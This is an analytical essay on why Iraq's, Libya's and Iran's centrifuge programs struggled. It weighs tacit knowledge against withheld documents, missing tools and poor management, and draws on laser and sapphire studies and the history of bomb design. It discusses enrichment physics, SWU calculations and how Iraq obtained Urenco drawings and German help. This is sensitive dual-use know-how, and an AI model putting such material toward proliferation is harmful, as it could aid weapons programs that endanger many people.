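# Tacit knowledge and manufacturing failure in national centrifuge programs, and whether a similar gap protects against dangerous AI

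## How gas centrifuges enrich uranium, and what tacit knowledge means

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter isotope, uranium-235, from the heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors run on uranium that is a few percent uranium-235. A bomb needs weapon-grade uranium, enriched to about 90 percent or more, and the same machines can make both. Since the 1970s, centrifuge designs have spread by theft and sale. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied blueprints while working for a contractor of Urenco, the British, German and Dutch enrichment company. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant and later sold designs and parts to other governments through a smuggling group known as the Khan network.

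Iraq, Libya and Iran all obtained designs and parts from abroad, but made little progress for years. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, date the start of Iraq's centrifuge program to the summer of 1987. With the help of German engineers, Iraq tested a modified version of an old Urenco design only days before the Gulf War stopped the work in January 1991. Libya told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that in 1997 it had received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges, Pakistan's first type, and most of the parts for 200 more. It then ordered 10,000 of the better P-2. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors in January 2004 found the parts and an entire machine shop still in their boxes. Libya never enriched any uranium. Iran got its first blueprints and components in 1987 but did not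 begin testing its first complete set of 164 linked machines until April 2006.

A common explanation is that drawings leave out the hands-on skill of the people who build the machines. If that is right, a group that obtained the design of a dangerous AI system might similarly lack the skill to build it. But the three programs lacked many things besides skill, and telling these apart takes some knowledge of what building a centrifuge requires.

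### What the machine does and why it is hard to build

The two isotopes are chemically identical, so ordinary chemical reactions can't separate them cleanly, but they differ in weight. In uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into the centrifuge, a molecule with the heavier isotope weighs less than one percent more than a molecule with the lighter one, uranium-235. Inside the rotor, a thin-walled spinning tube, the heavier molecules concentrate slightly more near the wall. A slow circulation of gas along the length of the tube then carries the lighter isotope toward one end and the heavier toward the other, which separates them much more than spinning alone would. One stream leaves slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer.

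A centrifuge's output depends more on its speed than on anything else. The physicist Paul Dirac derived a formula for a centrifuge's maximum output, which grows with the fourth power of the rotor wall's speed but only in direct proportion to the rotor's length. Real machines fall short of this, and Wood and colleagues put the practical dependence closer to the square of the speed. Designers can't keep raising the speed, because the rotor eventually tears apart. Its top speed is roughly proportional to the square root of its material's strength-to-density ratio. A material twice as strong for its weight therefore allows a speed about 1.4 times as high and, by the practical rule, about double the output. Centrifuge programs put so much effort into strong, light materials for this reason.

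A rotor has to be very well balanced as well as strong. If its weight is even slightly off the axis, it shakes, and at these speeds the shaking can destroy the machine. An uneven wall, gas condensing inside the tube, or dirt will unbalance it. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, reports that a significant number of Iran's early centrifuges became unbalanced and "turned to powder", in the words of Gholam-Reza Aqazadeh, then head of the country's atomic energy organisation. The engineers did not know why at first, but eventually worked out that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands and leaving traces of sweat and skin. The story comes from a television interview Aqazadeh gave in 2006, so it is the program's own account, and Carrigan guesses that the mistake delayed Iran by weeks rather than years.

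A long rotor, like a guitar string, has natural frequencies at which it bends back and forth, and when its spin rate matches one of them, the vibration builds up violently. Engineers call a centrifuge subcritical if it runs below the lowest of these frequencies and supercritical if it runs above it. A subcritical machine is short and tolerates imperfections better, but it enriches little uranium. A supercritical machine enriches more, but its rotor must pass through at least one dangerous speed every time it starts or stops. Designers can add flexible joints that damp the vibration and help the rotor pass through these speeds, but the joints must also be made precisely. A rotor that spins well at low speed may still fail as it accelerates.

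A single centrifuge, even a perfect one, is of little use. Natural uranium has roughly one atom of uranium-235 for every 140 of uranium-238, while weapon-grade uranium has about nine atoms of uranium-235 for every one of uranium-238. The ratio has to grow more than a thousandfold, but according to Wood and colleagues, a typical centrifuge separates the two streams by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Plants therefore pipe many centrifuges together in a cascade, where each stage enriches the gas a little further. Adding stages in series raises the enrichment, and adding machines in parallel within a stage raises the flow. Wood and colleagues estimate that first-generation machines need 30 to 40 stages to reach weapon-grade. This is consistent with the lower separation factor, since 1.2 multiplied by itself 39 times is a little over 1,200.

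A state that gets one centrifuge to spin must still make hundreds or thousands of nearly identical ones and keep most of them running at once for months. A workshop that makes one good rotor in ten tries can produce a prototype, but it will struggle to supply enough rotors for an enrichment plant.

### Measuring the work

The standard measure of enrichment effort, for machines and plants alike, is the separative work unit, or SWU. It is not a unit of energy. It comes from a function, also Dirac's, that assigns a value to uranium according to the share *x* of uranium-235 in it:

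V(x) = (2x − 1) ln [x / (1 − x)]

The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in. With P, W and F for the masses of product, waste and feed, that is

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F).

The formula gives about 193 SWU, or roughly 200, for each kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium made from natural uranium, if the waste still holds 0.3 percent uranium-235. Western officials arrived at the same round number when they reviewed a Japanese government estimate for North Korea, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They found that making 60 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in three years would take about 4,000 SWU a year, or 200 per kilogram.

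Iraq's plans show how the unit works. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) gives the centrifuge program's declared goal as 1,000 machines producing 10 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. At 200 SWU per kilogram, that takes 2,000 SWU, so each machine had to deliver about 2 SWU a year. *Background on Al Furat as Envisioned by Iraq in the 1980s* (Albright 2002) gives the same ratio, with 1,500 machines producing about 15 kilograms a year, which Albright counts as enough for one weapon.

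These machines had a modest output. The earliest Urenco models produced 1 SWU a year or less, and by 2004 the company's best were approaching 100. But the calculation assumes that every centrifuge works as designed. If a third of Iraq's 1,000 machines had been out of order at any time and the rest had reached only 1 SWU, the plant would have made about 3.3 kilograms a year, and the 15 kilograms for one weapon would have taken four and a half years. Albright writes that Iraqi planners wanted a factory able to make 1,000 centrifuges a year at first and 4,000 later because they expected to reject a large share of the components.

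### The falling cost of enrichment

The first large enrichment plants used a different method, gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. In 1940 American scientists thought diffusion and centrifuges were the two most likely ways to separate uranium isotopes on a large scale. *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, a US Energy Department history from OSTI, explains that diffusion seemed less prone to mechanical trouble. The wartime centrifuge effort failed because it lacked bearings that were reliable at very high speed.

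Diffusion avoided the fast-moving parts but required enormous plants. One diffusion stage separates the isotopes by a factor of at most 1.004, so getting from natural to weapon-grade uranium takes well over a thousand stages, each with its own pumping. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, writes that the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak. It enclosed forty-four acres under one roof, and by 1945 it was drawing nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. The blogger Milan quotes Kemp's description in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, people generally assumed that only the wealthiest industrialized countries could afford a diffusion plant.

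The centrifuge overturned that assumption once it had good bearings. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, worked out a reliable bearing arrangement in the Soviet Union and repeated the work at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s. American officials soon saw that centrifuges could make small, secret enrichment plants possible. The National Security Archive (2012), which publishes declassified US documents, released a half-century-old report in which the contractor Union Carbide judged that such a plant "would not be too difficult to build". The officials added that a country would first have to solve complex technical problems.

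According to Kemp, by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp put the price of such a plant in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

The contrast is real, but the costs aren't directly comparable because the Oak Ridge figures are for staff, floor space and power, while the 2014 figure is in dollars. Oak Ridge was also built to produce far more than one bomb's worth of uranium a year, so part of the drop reflects a smaller minimum useful plant size rather than a lower cost per SWU. Power per square meter of plant is a better comparison, and Wood and colleagues give about 160 watts for centrifuges and 10,000 for diffusion.

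The $20 million is also a minimum that assumes the team makes few expensive mistakes. Iraq spent more than $1 billion on at least five enrichment methods without getting a working plant. Its contracts for just two clean-room buildings at its planned centrifuge factory, for about 25 million German marks and 10 million British pounds, came to roughly $30 million at the exchange rates of the time. The factory was for thousands of machines, far more than Kemp's small plant would need, but the gap between the cheapest possible program and an actual one is still large.

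Kemp argues that centrifuges have become easier to build since the 1960s mostly because of improvements outside the centrifuge itself. In a line from a paper quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp writes that the technologies needed for nuclear weapons "have remained static", while the abilities of states have grown steadily. Machine tools, design methods and access to published information all improved, so a task that once required the best workshops in the world became possible in ordinary ones. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) writes that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s machine without foreign help or export-controlled materials. That makes the record of Iraq, Libya and Iran harder to explain, since all three had foreign help.

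### Four things a program can lack

The usual explanation distinguishes explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on without meeting, such as a blueprint, a parts list or a computer file. Carrigan quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge "that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People acquire it by practice or from someone who already has it, usually in person. The idea goes back to the chemist Michael Polanyi, and sociologists have since tested it in laboratories.

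Tacit knowledge comes in two kinds. Some skills can't be put into words, such as the feel by which an experienced machinist knows that a cut is going wrong, so each new group has to learn them again. Other knowledge is unwritten only because nobody thought to write it down, and it can stop being tacit as soon as someone does. The Iranian technicians who worked with bare hands seem to have lacked the second kind. Once the engineers had discovered the problem, anyone could put "wear gloves" in a manual.

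Tools can also replace manual skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, and now a laboratory needs only someone trained to run it. Much the same may have happened with precision manufacturing, which would fit Kemp's account of a fixed design that keeps getting easier to build. Dennis considers tacit knowledge moderately important and calls the lack of it a "show slower", because a weapons program without it will probably fail more often at the start, spend more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop.

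Writers on proliferation often blame a lack of tacit knowledge for delays that had other causes. A program can stall because someone is withholding written information, because it lacks a part, a material or a machine tool, or because its leaders run it badly. These problems differ from missing skill in what would fix them.

| What is missing | How it shows | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Staff have drawings, parts and tools, and still make bad machines | Practice, or time beside someone with the skill |
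| Withheld secrets | Someone has the information in writing and keeps it back | The document, or a leak of it |
| Parts or tools | Staff know what they need and can neither buy nor make it | A delivery, or better industry at home |
| Good management | People and equipment are there, and the program fails to put them to use | Different leaders, priorities or institutions |

The Smyth Report of 1945, the official American account of the wartime bomb project, is an example of deliberately withheld information. Dennis notes that it covers the uranium bomb at length and the plutonium bomb only briefly. The chemistry and machining of plutonium were among the project's secrets, so a reader who could not reproduce them from the report was hindered by censorship as well as a lack of skill. A seller can also withhold information from a customer by leaving a page out of the manual. From outside, this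 looks much like missing skill, because in both cases the buyer follows the instructions and the machine breaks.

Kemp emphasizes management most. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development program, and that political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Kemp added that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. A badly run program may end when it cannot buy a machine tool, whereas a well-run one will look for another way to make the part.

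The four gaps also differ in how long they last. A single leak can end a secret. Shortages of parts and tools ease as industry improves, but return when customs officers get better at stopping shipments. Skill takes time to build and is lost when skilled people leave. Bad management can last as long as the government that causes it.

Manufacturing failures seldom have one cause. In 1987 and 1988, Iraqi engineers tried to make parts for an early type of centrifuge but could not make them accurately enough. Albright attributes this to poor machine tools, inadequate quality control and a lack of experience in high-precision work. Bad tools are an equipment problem and inexperience is a lack of tacit knowledge, while quality control depends on both skill and management. The record does not show how much each contributed, and they probably made one another worse, since an inexperienced machinist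 makes even less accurate parts on a bad lathe.

Participants also disagree about causes, sometimes in ways that serve their own interests. In August 1987, Mahdi Obeidi's group in Iraq, which later built centrifuges, broke away from Jafar Dhia Jafar's main enrichment program. Inspectors mostly attributed the split to a personality clash and to the group's belief that Jafar's preferred method was progressing too slowly. Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear official, told Albright that Obeidi had promised to separate uranium by diffusion, failed, and then blamed Jafar for a lack of support. In Hamza's account, Obeidi presented a technical failure as a management problem, while the inspectors' account suggests that management was at fault.

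## Studies of how technical skill passes between people

Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist working in Britain, described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". He developed the idea partly for political reasons. Dennis recounts in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* that Polanyi feared governments were taking control of science, and that even in Britain the followers of J. D. Bernal wanted the state to plan research. If research depended on skills that only practising scientists had, officials could not run it. Polanyi therefore had a stake in the idea, which doesn't make it wrong, but others had to find out how much such skills matter in practice.

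The early history of the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, suggests that experienced builders matter a good deal. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on it, but according to Dennis, only people who had already built one could build another elsewhere. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked.

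### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, while it was still spreading between laboratories. Many laboratories had been trying to make such a laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced one in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped them.

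The laser suited this kind of study because it was small and fairly cheap (£500 to £2,000 for the equipment), and anyone could tell whether a copy worked. Someone who had built the simplest version before could make another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Go-betweens did not help, and two people told Collins of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

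Visits often had to be repeated, because the experts did not fully understand their own machines. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a builder who has only a circuit diagram and naturally puts a heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes one wire too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

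Sometimes the experts' instructions made a laser harder to build. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. But a British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

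Visitors gained information as well as skill. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that published articles never contain enough for anyone else to repeat the work. Some of the failures therefore came from withheld information, which a more candid article could have supplied. A later article did give scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that used it began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements.

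Collins concedes that a new, experimental field is unusually favourable to the thesis. The study also doesn't show that outsiders could never have built the laser without help. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser, so a lack of help might have delayed a strong team by months rather than years.

### Unwritten and unwritable knowledge

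Collins later refined the distinction between unwritten and unwritable knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) lists five kinds of knowledge that people pass on in person.

| Kind | Why it does not travel on paper | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | Yes |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not see that the learner needs telling, and the learner does not know what to ask | Yes, once they have watched each other work |
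| Ostensive | Words and pictures fail to convey it, but pointing at the thing works | Not adequately |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without realising that it matters | Yes, if research reveals it |
| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language grammatically | Perhaps never |

This definition of tacit knowledge is broad, since a leaked document could supply the concealed kind. Collins applied the list to measurements of the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire crystals, which physicists wanted for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A crystal has a higher Q if its vibrations die away more slowly. For about twenty years a Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature. Laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried to match them, but nobody outside Moscow had got above about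 50 million.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but the group still did not measure a high Q. The physicist returned the next summer, and after another week's work the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of its members then repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Glasgow group said they had mainly learned patience from their visitor. They used to accept a figure after a morning of consistent results, but he would go on making tiny adjustments for days. He also saved time by using a poorer vacuum for trial runs. According to an editorial in Nature, the thread holding the crystal needed grease, and one of the Russians sometimes ran it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

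This is better evidence than the laser study in one respect. Western physicists had suspected that the Russians had better crystals, but an American-grown crystal gave a similar result once the Glasgow group knew the method. But besides teaching technique, the visits convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian figures were genuine, so it kept trying through months of failure.

Collins found no uncognizable knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already had the same scientific training. The missing knowledge that held Glasgow back for years was mostly of kinds that someone could eventually put in a manual or build into a machine.

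### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea of tacit knowledge to the atomic bomb. Skills are lost if nobody passes them on. If bomb design depends on such skills and all work on it stopped for long enough, later engineers would have to reinvent the bomb even if they had the old drawings. The full argument appears again, almost unchanged, in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*.

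In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from gaps in written physics, including an unexpected property of plutonium, but many of the hardest problems were practical engineering.

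MacKenzie and Spinardi then interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. By that time designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, based on well-established physics and decades of test results, but they said they still relied on judgment to decide when to trust the programs. They said a new designer takes five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". By different counts, the United States had between fifty and seventy good designers in the late 1980s.

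Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in claiming that computers can't replace experience, which is an argument for more tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban also accepted that judgment mattered, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

The third body of evidence is the record of later bomb programs, which suggests that documents alone were not enough to copy a bomb quickly. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945, but copying it took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, had to justify his request for 70 people, and the job eventually took many times that number. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China and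 still needed several years to master part of it.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed in its first two tests although its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written. But Livermore had chosen a different kind of design, which weakens the case that the failures came from a lack of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi also report that, as far as anyone knows, every foreign program's first test succeeded, which counts against their argument.

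They conclude from all this that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense", and suggest that a break of about two generations might be enough for the skills to disappear. A much shorter break had already done some harm. Older staff recalled that after the United States stopped testing for about three years from 1958, their colleagues came to trust the computer programs too much, especially as experienced people left. A later test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how some weapons aged.

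MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their conclusion in several ways. Later engineers would know that a bomb is possible, which would keep them from giving up too early or trying too many approaches. They could also learn related skills in nuclear power and conventional weapons work. The historical delays are hard to interpret because nearly every program had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium while it designed the bomb, and some had more money and urgency than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore refuse to say how many months or years a lack of skill adds.

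The need for judgment may also be greatest for the sophisticated weapons that Mackenzie and Spinardi's interviewees designed. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they warn that nothing in their research rules out someone building a crude device fairly quickly. In the Nth Country Experiment, Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a design, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates. But they were working on paper, and most of the trouble in the historical programs came in making things.

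### Objections to the argument

The sociologist Benjamin Sims argues that people negotiate tacit knowledge within organisations, where they have to agree on whose judgment counts and what is good enough. He objects to treating it as an individual expert's possession. If he is right, hiring one expert might achieve little, because the expert's old colleagues and their shared standards would stay behind.

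MacKenzie and Spinardi's account is compatible with much of this. They describe a laboratory where senior designers reviewed every proposal before it went into production. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers also handled 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system to decide whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. Collins later moved in the same direction. According to Taber's (2013) review of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins came to see an important part of tacit knowledge as belonging to a society rather than to individuals. If so, losing an organisation could matter as much as losing its experts, and rebuilding one would take more than a few visits.

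A more damaging objection is that every later bomb program that persisted reinvented what it lacked. The first bomb builders had no experience with bombs either. Dennis points out that they drew on skills from other fields and even hobbies, since many American physicists of the 1930s had learned to solder, trace faults and read circuit diagrams as radio amateurs. This helps explain why Dennis thinks missing skill only slows a program. Dennis argues that the delay is still useful because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work.

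MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves claim little more than that. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. But nearly all the programs they examine succeeded, so it is hard to tell how often a lack of skill helped to end one. The exception is Iraq, which had bought much of the equipment it needed and still had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame much of this on a shortage of skilled staff, though an Israeli air raid had also disabled a reactor that Iraq may have planned to use to make plutonium. The centrifuge programs offer more evidence about failure, because neither Iraq nor Libya ever got a working plant.

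### A test by personal contact

The theory can be tested against the national centrifuge programs. If a team has the drawings, parts and tools but fails because it lacks skill, help from someone who has done the work should succeed where more documents would not. If the problem is bad management or a missing machine tool, advice alone should make much less difference.

Britain's bomb program shows why the test needs care. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took five years to build its first bomb, longer than the Soviet Union took with documents alone. Britain had fewer resources, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. The Los Alamos veterans had also not done every job there and, as with the laser, could pass on only what they had done themselves. Their knowledge of how to work plutonium was "sketchy".

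Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for important work but often sent their own scientists abroad to train. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Investigators who look for foreign experts only at a program's own sites may therefore miss much of what its scientists learned from them elsewhere.

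A visitor who teaches a team may also bring secret documents or spare parts, so a sudden improvement after the visit is weak evidence that skill was passed on. The best evidence would be a team that had failed with adequate drawings and equipment, then succeeded after an experienced person showed it what to do. Iraq is the obvious case to examine, because German engineers came to help after Iraqi staff had failed to make accurate centrifuge parts.

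## Iraq, 1987 to 1991: from failed parts to a working test centrifuge

Iraq had a test centrifuge running on uranium gas about two years after it received good drawings, despite its program's reputation for failure. War and a trade embargo then stopped the work before Iraq had tried mass production. In the program's first year, Mahdi Obeidi's engineers had worked mainly from published papers, with little success. Classified documents and an experienced German adviser then arrived on the same flight, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

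### How the story came out

Iraq's declarations to inspectors in April 1991 left out the program's two main sites, the research centre at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, and the factory under construction at Al Furat, south of the city. According to the IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997), Iraq went on hiding parts of the centrifuge work until August 1995. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister who had overseen the program, defected that month. Iraqi officials then handed over a cache of documents from a farm and withdrew the explanations they had invented to protect their foreign helpers.

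Even after that, they interpreted the inspectors' questions as narrowly as they could. But the IAEA judged that their account of the basic single-rotor centrifuge fitted the surviving documents, the program's resources and timetable, and the state of its buildings. It was less sure of their claim to have done only a little exploratory work on longer, more powerful machines, because few documents on that work had turned up. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) records that member states also lent experts to go through the centrifuge drawings and work out how much had come from abroad.

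Iraq said it had made only a few kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. CIA analysts thought this was too little given the progress on the centrifuges, and suspected that Iraq was hiding more of the gas or the means to make it. Iraqi officials told the IAEA that they had never given large-scale gas production the same priority as the centrifuges. If that is true, the program might have ended up with many centrifuges and too little gas to run them.

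The main sources on what happened inside the workshops are the people who were there. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a two-part history from 2003 on the website Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, draws on interviews with Iraqis and Germans and on evidence from German trials. The website belongs to the institute founded by David Albright, who took part in the inspections and also wrote the standard overview of the program. Where the overview and the 2003 history agree, both often rely on the same interviews. The Germans had reason to play down what they knew about the purpose of their work, and the Iraqis had reason to play down how far they had got, so the most useful statements are admissions that went against the speaker's own interest.

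### A machine from published papers

In 1981 Iraqi planners rejected centrifuges as too difficult for the country. Obeidi's group began work on them in August 1987, starting with a design that the American physicist Jesse Beams had developed in the 1930s and 1940s. According to Albright, the group chose it because useful mechanical information about it had been published. The engineers knew that better designs existed, but they expected to learn from this one.

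The Iraqi team had built its first centrifuge by the end of 1987. It shook too much, sealed poorly and used too much power, and the team spent most of the next two years modifying it. They ran their tests in pits with thick concrete walls, in case the heavy casing broke loose at speed.

The group did not trust Iraq's workshops to make precision parts unaided, so it supervised the machining and checked the parts with the manufacturer. It still had to reject a large share of them because the workshops had poor machine tools, lacked experience and were short of suitable cutting tools.

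For a long time, the engineers did not know why the centrifuge would not reach its intended speed. They then bought a sophisticated balancing machine from Germany and found that the workshops had machined the rotating parts badly, leaving them out of balance. The centrifuge ran much faster once the engineers corrected this, though the better bearings and computer programs they were importing at about this time may also have helped.

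The group mainly lacked a tool here, but experience would have helped. Someone who had built centrifuges before would probably have suspected imbalance early and might have insisted on buying a balancing machine at the start. The engineers had poor instruments and, by Albright's account, little theoretical understanding of fast-spinning machinery, so they did not know what to measure.

The Beams machine never became useful for enrichment. With gas inside, it turned too slowly to noticeably separate uranium isotopes, and the engineers tested it only on a mixture of other gases. In 1988 they had imagined a plant with 4,000 of these machines, each delivering about 0.5 SWU a year. They cancelled the design in mid-1989 but kept working on it until late that year to train staff.

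### The drawings arrive

By early 1988 the group was looking for help abroad. Iraq had bought a share of H+H Metalform, a German company that made machines for forming thin-walled metal tubes. Adel Ali Ridha, who was in charge of materials, said he asked H+H for help with centrifuges. Dietrich Hinze, a co-owner of H+H, denied that the request was so direct. H+H soon brought in Walter Busse, who had been in charge of making steel centrifuge parts at MAN, a German engineering company that had developed machines for Urenco.

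Busse recommended a former colleague, the physical chemist Bruno Stemmler. Stemmler had run MAN's first separation laboratory, with about 20 test machines, until he lost the post in 1972. He was still bitter about losing it and thought MAN underpaid him.

In August 1988 Busse, Stemmler and Hinze flew to Baghdad together. At Frankfurt airport Stemmler opened a blue cloth bag and showed Busse a stack of centrifuge documents 20 to 30 centimetres thick. Hinze saw them, became nervous and changed seats, using Stemmler's heavy smoking as an excuse. Over dinner in Baghdad Hinze asked whether carrying the papers wasn't dangerous, and Stemmler replied that the "documents are my know-how".

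The bag held classified drawings of early Urenco-type machines, which were much more efficient than the Beams design. Senior Iraqis later said that the visit "provided a clear road" for building one. Until then, their main obstacle had been that governments and companies withheld the best designs from countries like Iraq.

Stemmler also had useful knowledge that was not in the bag. On the same trip, the Iraqis took him to Rashdiya, where a vacuum problem was holding up tests of the Beams machine. He could hear the test stands as he approached, which confirmed that the vacuum system was at fault, and he fixed it fairly easily. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks calls this help mundane but says it removed an important bottleneck. Busse similarly impressed the Iraqis by getting a large drill in an arms factory to work after two days.

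Albright calls the drawings critical but not sufficient, because they did not specify all the parts, and writes that the Iraqis worked out the detailed specifications without foreign help. The 2003 history gives the Germans more credit. The group produced four different designs between September 1988 and February 1989, and the history takes the changes in them as a sign of considerable continuing advice from Busse and Stemmler. Both accounts can be true if the Germans advised on the main choices and left the details to the Iraqis.

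Iraq also sent people abroad to learn, which Carrigan found that successful nuclear programs usually did. In the second half of 1989, about 20 Iraqis took courses at a German company that built cascades for Urenco. Each stayed four days to ten weeks and studied subjects with many civilian uses, such as welding and vacuum technology. They later said that they had also slipped into classified areas and copied the layout of the cascade pipes. The company did not know the true purpose of the training and cancelled a second round in 1990 as the West German government grew suspicious.

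### The steel rotors fail

The first designs used high-strength steel rotors. Iraq could not yet make them, so H+H agreed in late 1988 or early 1989 to supply about 50. H+H also signed a contract in December 1988 to sell Iraq a forming machine so that Iraq could later make its own rotors. But H+H could not produce rotors that met the specification.

By the summer of 1989 this had become a crisis. H+H employees later testified that they worked long hours to make acceptable rotors. At a meeting in Baghdad that July, the Iraqis recorded that the company "must put much more efforts" into the job. They also told H+H not to ship the forming machine until the company had shown that the machine could do the work.

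The program's most serious manufacturing failure happened in a German factory, with a German expert advising. Busse had made these rotors before, so a lack of contact with an experienced person can't explain the failure. The work had been difficult even at MAN. A former senior scientist there said the company kept its first good tube as a prized object.

Hinze eventually concluded that some parts of H+H's machines were not precise enough for centrifuge rotors. His admission is fairly credible because he had good reason to blame his customers instead. It also fits what he saw in Brazil, where engineers using an H+H machine could not make rotor walls accurately enough. Poor tools therefore seem to have been the main obstacle. H+H also lacked experience, since Hinze said its staff learned a good deal from their failed attempts. Iraq still had not mastered steel rotors by 1990, after the machine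 had arrived.

### Schaab and the first working centrifuge

Stemmler's friend Karl-Heinz Schaab could make rotors from carbon fibre. Schaab had been a laboratory technician at MAN from 1970 to 1982 and now ran a small company with his wife. Iraq had shown no interest in carbon fibre when Stemmler first suggested it in 1988. When it had problems with the steel rotors, it began work on both steel and carbon-fibre rotors, and by 1990 it may have been starting to prefer carbon fibre.

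Obeidi said that Schaab was "very good with his hands", and Albright reports that the Iraqis valued him for this above the other foreign experts. The second part of *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* recounts that Schaab supplied 38 carbon-fibre rotors, other parts and test equipment, and helped to put them together. In September 1989 he and Hinze agreed with the Iraqis on a list of equipment and tests for the prototype. A former MAN scientist who later read it said that the Iraqis could not have drawn up the equipment list themselves, though the items were not especially hard to make. In this case the Iraqis lacked knowledge that an expert could write down in a few pages.

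Schaab thought that Iraq had knowledgeable senior engineers, many of whom had studied in the United States or Europe, and people to operate the machines. It lacked the technicians in between, who could turn a design into a series of machining steps. Schaab filled some of this gap himself. He also complained that the Iraqis often asked for parts ten times more accurate than they needed because they believed greater accuracy would improve their chances. This made many of their orders nearly impossible to fill. Some of the laser builders whom Collins studied had made a similar mistake with their electrodes.

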